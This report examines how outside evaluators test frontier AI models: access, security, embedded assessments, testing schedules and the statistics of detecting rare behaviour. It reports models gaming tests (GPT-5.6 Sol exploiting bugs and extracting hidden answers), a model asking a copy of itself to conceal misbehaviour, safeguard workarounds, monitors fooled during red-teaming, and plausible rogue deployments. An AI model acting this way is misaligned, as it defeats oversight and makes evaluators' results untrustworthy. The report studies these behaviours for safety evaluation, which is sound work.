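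When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written replies to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Unlike a questionnaire, an interview lets the tester follow up on a vague answer. However, an employee can sincerely give a wrong answer, and the company usually knows which employee the tester spoke to.

### The package for GPT-5.6 Sol

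METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what one of the better packages looked like in the middle of 2026. According to METR, OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through an API (a software connection that leaves the model on the developer's computers);
- the raw chain of thought, also through an API;
- a guide to setting up the Codex harness;
- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot on frontier risk.

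OpenAI also shared scores on other benchmarks and told METR about incidents involving the model inside the company.

This is close to AL1. METR did not list fine-tuning, log-probabilities or earlier training checkpoints, so it still lacked the fine-tuning access that its predecessor had asked for in 2023.

The package still let METR run its own software tasks on the model and read the reasoning behind the answers. But the model cheated so often that METR did not trust the resulting measurement. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company it was checking.

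The incident reports had the same weakness. In some of the incidents, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught this and passed it on, since a company that notices such things would probably notice worse. But METR wrote that if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, it might have learned to hide them. A traditional test before release could not determine whether it had, because that would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

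The package was therefore adequate for roughly judging the model's abilities, though fine-tuning would have helped. It was much weaker for judging whether the model could be trusted, which would have required going inside the company.

### Keeping access secure

Developers who refuse deeper access usually cite security, with some reason. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and its full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

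Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to put the worry on a firmer footing. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- theft of the know-how to build a similar one;
- tampering with the model;
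- defeat of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that stays open after the work has ended.

They then rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk.

Hurel and colleagues rate even ordinary prompting as a high risk for helping people defeat safeguards and a medium risk for theft, since a rival can train an imitation on a large enough collection of the model's answers. They rate permission to read the model's internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. They rate permission to change the internals as the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove the safety training. The ratings are only indicative, and many of the incidents behind them did not involve evaluators.

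This seems to conflict with the view that AL2 is easy to achieve, because fine-tuning changes the model. The conflict mostly disappears if the tester fine-tunes a separate copy. The paper recommends, among other controls, doing this work in a sandbox so that a tampered copy can't reach customers. The copy may still be dangerous if someone else gains access to it, so the tester's credentials need the same protection as those for a helpful-only version.

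Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels from the January paper but move raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions from AL1 to AL2. A developer that promises "AL1 access" should therefore say which paper's list it is using.

Most of the other recommended controls are common in ordinary computer security. Before the work starts, the developer vets the people involved and checks the evaluator's security. The contract prohibits the evaluator from collecting the model's answers to train an imitation, and requires it to destroy data afterwards. During the test, the model stays on the developer's machines, behind an interface that permits only what the evaluation needs. Evaluators log in with hardware keys, and the developer keeps a record of each session. For white-box work, the developer can use a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer designed to prevent outsiders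 from copying its contents. The evaluators' credentials expire automatically when the work is finished.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all of the technical controls and both sides jointly responsible for the contractual ones. A developer that says deeper access would be unsafe could therefore often build the controls needed to make it safe. But secure enclaves require all the parties to be online at the same time, and privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

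Evaluators can be targets too. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's API keys and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A standing body would be a much more attractive target because it would hold credentials for unreleased models from several developers, so it would have to pay for serious security from the start.

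Testers also need to keep some test questions secret from developers, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If a developer sees the questions, those questions may end up in the next model's training data, and a good score will then mean little. Running a test through the developer's API or on its premises exposes the questions to the developer. The problem is worst for a permanent body, which would use the same tasks on many models.

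### Evaluators inside the company

Since March 2026, some developers have brought outside evaluators into the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which outsiders, usually working in the company's offices, get access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site.

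Having outside evaluators work on-site can help address a developer's security concerns. An evaluator who uses a company laptop in a company office does not need credentials that travel over the internet, and the company can control what information leaves. The evaluator can also ask the engineer who built the system about unexpected findings.

The drawback of having evaluators on site is that they learn things by accident, from overheard conversations or systems outside their remit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, separate workspaces and a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a rule could pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

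Testers working on site can still lack good access. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the hack of Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

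Under a longer-term arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use the company's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has had early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

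In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders had no way to check claims of this kind when Mythos Preview launched. The published version included METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

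OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with four organisations that have different jobs:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, evaluations and internal use. The team gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and conversations with researchers.
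- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the access that the two sides agree.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December. It gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, as well as raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts.
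- **Goodfire**, a company that specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), will analyse model internals during training.

Goodfire has much deeper access to the model than any outside evaluator had to a closed model in January. However, its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire's work is closer to supplementing OpenAI's expertise than to confirming its claims.

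### Does testing the final checkpoint come too late?

Apollo Research thinks that testing only the model before release is not enough, for three reasons. First, a misaligned model used inside the company could start running unauthorised copies of itself, or poison the training of its successor, long before anyone plans a release. Second, Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and testers who are given only the model can't see those procedures. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave well while it is being tested.

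Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims a developer should be able to make before it continues building frontier models: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice if it did. An outsider can run strong tests with only the final checkpoint, but the checkpoint contains no readable record of what training rewarded or what earlier versions did inside the company.

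Apollo benefits from this argument because it is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. But METR reached much the same view after testing GPT-5.6 Sol the older way, and the Hugging Face hack is hard to dismiss.

The main reply is that early testing has its own flaw, which Charnock and colleagues pointed out in their paper on access levels. A model may change a lot during a 20-day test before release, so the version evaluators examined may differ too much from the one the public gets. In 2023 METR's predecessor had the opposite problem from Apollo. It had not tested the final version of GPT-4 and asked for it. For some risks the final version is also the right one to test, because someone who wants help making a weapon will use the released product with whatever safeguards it has at the time.

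Both sides are right about different risks, which is a good reason to test more than once. UK AISI has described a scheme in which evaluators would test a model during training if it passed the previous best on general benchmarks, again after a major update or a new tool, and again when outside research made it possible to get better performance from the model. This would be expensive if every test needed a new contract and new tasks, so the scheme suits an evaluator with a permanent agreement.

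### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Mowshowitz argued that the November agreements fell short of Altman's pledge, though he was glad they existed at all and thought the four organisations were good choices. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with the American government in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger commitment.

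Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

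OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it gives each assessor the resources its evaluation needs. That approach is defensible, since security specialists generally recommend giving people only the access their work requires, and Transluce does not need OpenAI's whole code base to judge a set of alignment tests. Transluce expects to do a more complete assessment, with broader and deeper access, in early 2027. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can say so publicly and explain how the refusal affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

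This does not quite answer the complaint, because if OpenAI decides what an evaluation needs, the evaluator will mostly examine what OpenAI already considers important. Employees' access is valuable partly because they can come across problems nobody had thought to include. Charnock and colleagues suggest a better default, in which evaluators get any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. OpenAI could adopt that rule without giving anyone unlimited access. Its choice in 2027 will show fairly clearly whether Mowshowitz was right to worry.

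### Dependence on the host

A more basic objection is that an inspector invited by the company it inspects can't be a meaningful check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

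Working on site could strengthen an evaluator's ties to the developer. Even an honest evaluator may come to share the assumptions of friendly, well-informed colleagues after months among them, and may phrase findings gently in the hope of being invited to the next project.

The AI Evaluator Forum tries to address this by setting conditions for both companies and evaluators. Companies should not own or govern the evaluators they admit, and evaluators should have no other significant business with them. Evaluators should have secure funding and protection from retaliatory lawsuits, so that an unwelcome finding does not put them out of work. They should also be able to speak directly to the company's board. Anthropic has accepted part of this, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

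These conditions would reduce the financial pressure and some of the fear of reprisal. They would do less about friendships, for which a better remedy is probably to have several organisations at each company, as the forum recommends. OpenAI has four, but they are working on different questions, so for now there will be few chances to compare two organisations' conclusions from the same evidence.

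Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, as EconoTimes reported. A conclusion based on internal documents and private conversations is hard for anyone else to check. If an embedded team also runs a standard set of tests, a second team can repeat them on the same model and compare the results. A permanent testing body could maintain such a set and rotate its staff between companies.

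Developers can still withdraw evaluators' access. Expelling them would attract a lot of attention, particularly if the evaluators could explain publicly what they had been examining, but a developer could achieve nearly the same result quietly by narrowing the next agreement or choosing a more agreeable organisation. Only an enforceable contract or a legal right of access would prevent that.

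## Fitting a test into the release schedule

An evaluator with good access still has to finish testing before the developer decides on release. METR's process takes one or two weeks when its tasks are ready, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic gave it about that long. Whether that is enough depends on how much work the evaluator can do before the model arrives and how rare the targeted behaviour is.

### The steps of a test

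The first step is a contract that settles which versions of the model the evaluator gets, what the evaluator must keep secret and who may publish what. An evaluator can save time by signing one contract for a series of models. METR seems to have done this with Anthropic, since its summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 all mention an unpaid agreement for assessing AI research and development. To save more time, Charnock and colleagues suggest following a common standard, which leaves less to negotiate, and having the developer appoint one person to coordinate the test.

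Next, the evaluator needs accounts on the developer's system, with a query limit high enough for many simultaneous runs. Staff can rehearse this on the developer's current public model and adapt their harness to it. The developer can also send instructions ahead of time, such as OpenAI's guide to its Codex harness. A new testing body would not have to build everything itself. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud, as open-source software, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

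Testers can't begin elicitation until they have the model. They try different prompts, tools and time limits, and keep the combination that gets the best performance. Settings that suited the previous model may limit the new one's performance, so testers can't reuse them without checking that they still work.

The team then does the main runs, and reviewers read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. They look for broken tasks, refusals that look like failures, and cheating, which made METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. Next, a second person checks the scoring and the statistics, and the team repeats any runs that failed for technical reasons.

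Finally, the developer replies to a draft and the evaluator finishes the report. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides can agree in advance on a deadline for this reply and on what grounds the developer may ask for changes.

The table shows how a small, well-prepared team might spend ten working days. The durations are only an illustration.

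| Step | What the evaluator can prepare | What has to wait for the model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The whole contract | Adding the new model to it | 0 |
| Accounts | Logins, query limits, security checks | A trial connection | ½ |
| Harness | Nearly everything, using an older model | Fixes for new features | 1 |
| Elicitation | A list of prompts and settings | Trying them out | 2 |
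| Runs | Tasks, scoring, computing | The runs themselves | 2½ |
| Transcript review | Instructions and trained reviewers | The reading | 2 |
| Quality checks | Code for the analysis | Repeat runs, a second opinion | 1 |
| Developer's reply | A deadline and grounds for changes | The reply | ½ |
| Report | A template | The findings | ½ |

This plan has no slack. If the team has to spend three days writing a harness after the model arrives, it will probably cut those days from elicitation and review, and a reader of the report would have trouble noticing the cut.

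### How long testers get

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later allowed more time, giving METR ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026. METR also had ten business days with Opus 5.5, released on 22 September.

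Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. As of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20.

These figures measure access to the model, which isn't quite the same as the testing window. After access ends, an evaluator can still read transcripts but can't repeat a test that turns out to have been broken.

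METR used its ten days to run three tasks on Mythos 5.1 and five on Opus 5.5, and it called both evaluations preliminary. That fits the view of Charnock and colleagues that one to three weeks is often only long enough to find obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, evaluators can use existing tools and public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new methods or re-run failed tests. With 20 days or more, they can build tests for the particular model and repeat them. This comparison assumes a fixed number of staff. A larger team could read the transcripts faster, but it couldn't shorten an eight-hour run.

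Anthropic's releases in 2026 came too close together for 20 business days of testing to fit easily between them. Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026) dates Claude Opus 4.7 to 16 April, Opus 4.8 to 28 May, Opus 5 to 24 July and Opus 5.5 to 22 September, which puts the Opus releases six to nine weeks apart. Anthropic also sells a second line as Fable, for general use, and Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Version 5.1 of that line came out on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the next version on 9 November.

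Counting both lines, the gaps between launches from 24 July to 9 November were 39, 21 and 48 days. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days. To have that long with Opus 5.5, an evaluator would have needed the model about a week before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Giving each of the three later models 28 days would have filled 84 of the 108 days for one developer alone. A body that served several developers on similar schedules would need more than one team.

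Evaluations of different models probably overlap already. METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, the day after Opus 5.5 came out, so it had most likely been working on both at once.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

One genuine success may show that a model can complete a difficult task, but finding out whether it occasionally does something it shouldn't takes many more runs.

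Suppose that a model sabotages its work in 1 per cent of runs, and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance that any one run looks normal is 0.99, so the chance that n runs all look normal is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case needs that figure to be no higher than 0.05:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

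The tester therefore needs 299 runs. If each run takes eight hours and forty go in parallel, they take about 60 hours in total. If reviewing each transcript takes a person 20 minutes, the review takes about 100 staff hours, or two and a half working days for a team of five. The runs and the review just about fit into a ten-day test.

The same calculation for rarer behaviours gives these results:

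| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed | Running time, forty in parallel | Staff time for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 60 hours | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599 hours (25 days) | 998 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,991 hours (250 days) | 9,985 hours |

At 0.1 per cent, the test no longer fits the schedule. Running it would take nearly all of the 28 calendar days in the European period, leaving too little time to finish the review. With more computing power, and if the developer allowed enough queries, testers could do 143 runs at a time and finish running the test in a week. But thirteen people would still have to spend ten full working days reading transcripts.

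Developers do worry about behaviours this rare. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1, like Opus 5 before it, working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. The rate per run would be higher, since a long run contains many outputs. If a run had 300 outputs, each with an independent 0.01 per cent chance of a workaround, about 3 per cent of runs would contain at least one. But Anthropic found these cases by monitoring its own staff's everyday use of the model, and an outside evaluator with ten days can't generate nearly as many outputs.

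A smaller test may well miss a rare behaviour. One that occurs in 1 per cent of runs has only a 32 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 38 runs. METR used 38 tasks in its main test of Mythos 5, though it was measuring ability rather than looking for rare behaviour. Seeing a behaviour once also doesn't establish how common it is. One case in 299 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.01 per cent to nearly 2 per cent.

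All these calculations assume independent runs, but testers usually repeat a limited set of tasks in the same harness. Suppose a tester makes 300 runs, ten on each of 30 tasks, and 1 per cent of all possible tasks always trigger the behaviour while the rest never do. All ten runs on a task will then have the same result, so the tester has 30 chances to see the behaviour instead of 300, and the probability of seeing it falls from 95 per cent to 26 per cent.

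Real models probably fall between these extremes. Using 300 different tasks would fix this problem, but someone has to write them. If the model recognises the harness as a test and behaves well throughout, extra runs won't help.

Log-probabilities reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs, but mainly in tests with short answers. It is less clear how much they would help with an eight-hour run, whose outcome may depend on thousands of small choices.

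### Testing minor updates lightly

Evaluators can save time by sorting models into testing tiers and keeping full tests for large changes, as UK AISI has proposed.

METR did something similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. After testing GPT-5 that August, it had concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself and running outside human control. So for the new model, it mainly had to establish that the improvement was small. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the trend. It also judged that OpenAI had made no changes relevant to these risks in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could do in its environment.

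That second judgement shows one weakness of tiers. An evaluator can't work out a model's training incentives from its answers, so how closely anyone examines the model depends partly on the developer's own account of them.

Small improvements also add up across releases. On Anthropic's internal capability index, Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, each with a 95 per cent interval at least nine points wide. None of these models looks like a major step from the one before, so a careless tier system could give all of them light tests. Comparing each new model with the last one that had a full test would be safer.

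General ability predicts some risks poorly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It did no better than Mythos Preview on a similar test, SHADE-Arena, so the evidence is mixed. But an evaluator who relied on the capability index to choose a tier would have had no particular reason to check for a difference. Even a light test should include a few tasks on behaviour and on evading oversight.

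### Testing an earlier checkpoint

UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar enough to the final version to stand in for it. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 using a snapshot labeled "Model 3 Early" in its later assessment of Anthropic. It made its observations 47 days before the release, so a developer could have nearly seven weeks to add safeguards or change its plans. An evaluator who waits for the final version can't give a developer nearly as much time.

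The risk is that the final version differs from the snapshot. METR believed the snapshot was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with easily verified results. A finding like this probably still holds at launch, because further training usually adds ability. It is riskier to assume that a model that failed a dangerous task in September would still fail it in November, or that a well-behaved model would still behave well. AISI's first published figures for Mythos Preview had this problem because they came from a weaker version.

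The obvious remedy is a short confirmation test on the final version, using a sample of the same tasks. This should catch a large jump in ability but would probably miss a change in rare behaviour. If the proxy misbehaved in 1 per cent of runs and the release version in 2 per cent, the evaluator would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

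How similar a proxy has to be is still an open question. Until it is answered, the developer should at least tell the evaluator what training followed the proxy, and the contract should provide for a longer second test if that training was substantial.

### Preparing tasks in advance

Preparing tasks in advance saves an evaluator more time than any other preparation, and having more tasks also makes the results more precise. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its time-horizon suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR still described its intervals as very wide.

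Models soon exceeded what even the larger suite could measure. In June, METR could not find the limit of Mythos 5's abilities. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Reusing a task creates a different problem, because a developer may train its models to do well on similar tasks. METR tested Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. When it tested the first of these models, METR already thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models' training for similar tasks. Yet strong performance on the speedrun was one of METR's main reasons for calling Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward. The other reasons were a questionnaire and an interview,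 both from Anthropic.

Evaluators in a hurry will also be tempted to prepare tasks that a computer can score, which are often the tasks that models do best. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Opus 5 on the speedrun, but it was below expert level on METR's two more open-ended tasks, writing a research report and reasoning about conceptual arguments. If METR had run only the speedrun, it could easily have overestimated how much the model would accelerate AI research.

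### Letting software read the transcripts

Automated review would save the most staff time in the worked example. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of runs, so that 2,995 runs contain about three cases. If the reviewing software catches all three and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the normal runs, staff have to read about 33 transcripts, which takes 11 hours instead of the 998 needed to read them all.

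The software will miss some cases. If it misses one in five, the tester needs 3,744 runs for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The larger difficulty is that the tester doesn't know how many the software misses. Reading a random sample of 100 unflagged transcripts would almost never find a missed case, because missed cases are so rare. Testers can plant transcripts of known misbehaviour to see whether the software flags them, but this only measures how well it detects the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

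A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and played the part of a misbehaving model. METR reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The nearest equivalent for a model is its raw chain of thought, so an evaluator that plans to rely on automated review should insist on access to it. The evaluator should still have people read some transcripts in full.

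### Assessing the company instead of the model

The most radical option is to stop tying assessments to releases. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such exercises so far, one in February and March 2026 and one from August to October.

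The first assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR had access to their most capable internal models. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Testing a model at launch could not have supported the second conclusion, which depends on the company's ability to investigate as well as on the model. For risks from misalignment, METR considers periodic assessment much more promising than assessing one model at release.

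The drawback is that the results arrive late. METR published the first report on 19 May, about seven weeks after the end of the period it covered, and expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In the second exercise, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after that date, and Anthropic had released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

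Periodic assessments are therefore a poor replacement for testing each model, but they could make those tests shorter. METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 already refers readers to its October assessment of AI research at Anthropic for the broader picture. An evaluator with a recent assessment to build on can concentrate on whether the new model undermines any of the earlier conclusions. Ten business days may be enough for that if the evaluator has also seen an early checkpoint and has its tasks ready. For a developer it has never assessed, or a model that is a large step forward, 20 business days is a more realistic minimum.

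## Test conditions and what a result can support

Even with enough time, an evaluator still has to decide exactly what to test, because developers' claims about new models are often too vague to prove or refute. A typical claim, "this model is unusually good at attacking software", could mean that the model finds flaws in programs, or that it writes working exploits for flaws other people have found. It could describe the product on sale or a version without refusals, and "unusually" could mean compared with last year's models or with human experts.

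### From a claim to a test

Suppose the evaluator decides to test exploit writing, using 60 flaws that software companies patched too recently for the model to have read about them in training. It then has to make at least nine more decisions before the first run. The choices in this table are invented.

| To settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The release candidate, identified by version number and date |
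| Safeguards | A helpful-only version with the safety filters off |
| Harness | The same harness for every model, adjusted on separate practice tasks |
| Tools | A command line, a debugger and the program's source code, but no internet |
| Budget | Five attempts at each flaw, with up to 20 million tokens per attempt |
| Comparison models | The two best models already on sale, with the same safeguards off and the same budget |
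| Human baseline | Three professionals try 20 of the flaws, with up to 16 hours for each |
| Scoring rule | The model gets credit for a flaw if at least one exploit works on a fresh copy of the program; tampering with the test counts as failure |
| Threshold | Working exploits for at least 15 more flaws than the better comparison model |

The threshold has to allow for chance. If two models were equally good, a gap of 15 or more flaws out of 60 would appear less than one time in a hundred. If the new model's true advantage were 15 flaws, the test would show a gap of five or fewer about 4 per cent of the time. Both figures assume the flaws are independent. The evaluator could therefore announce in advance that a gap of 15 or more supports the claim, a gap of five or fewer counts against it, and anything in between is inconclusive.

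The human baseline shows how hard the flaws are to exploit. Without it, a reader who learns that the model exploited 35 of them can't tell whether that would take an expert an afternoon or a year. The row on comparison models is hard to fill in because the evaluator needs permission from rival developers to switch off the safeguards on their models. A standing body with several access agreements could get that permission in advance.

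A change of harness can matter as much as a change of model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test an agent. According to the trade site Blockchain News, OpenAI's example was GPT-5.5, which did much better on hacking tasks when the harness used "compaction", a method for managing the model's context over a long task. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the tools, budgets and configurations they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says misuse is hard to anticipate because a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and the systems around it.

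If evaluators make these choices after seeing the scores, they can pick whichever combination gives the answer they wanted, perhaps without noticing. In June 2026, the choice of scoring rule changed one result more than twentyfold.

### Time horizon

That result was a time horizon, METR's measure of how difficult a task a model can complete. For most tasks, METR judges the difficulty by averaging the times of the paid professionals who succeed. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

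p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b is how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success.

METR (2026) explains that a four-hour time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. People often take it to mean that the model can work alone for four hours, but models usually finish much faster than people. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so the model won't succeed half the time on every four-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from professionals who haven't seen the code before, so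 METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee.

The estimates are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, though the models had not changed.

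The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore much better for tracking progress over several years than for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold.

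Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

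### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task rules out. In one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

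METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

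A simplified example shows how the scoring rule can have such an effect. Suppose that on tasks that take people 16 hours, a model succeeds without cheating in 40 per cent of runs, cheats in 30 per cent and fails in 30 per cent. Suppose also that its odds of success halve each time task length doubles (b = 1 in the formula). Its time horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by its odds of success on these tasks. If cheating counts as failure, the odds are 40 to 60 and the time horizon is 10.7 hours. If runs with cheating are excluded, the odds are 40 to 30 and the time horizon is 21.3 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are 70 to 30 and the time horizon is 37.3 hours.

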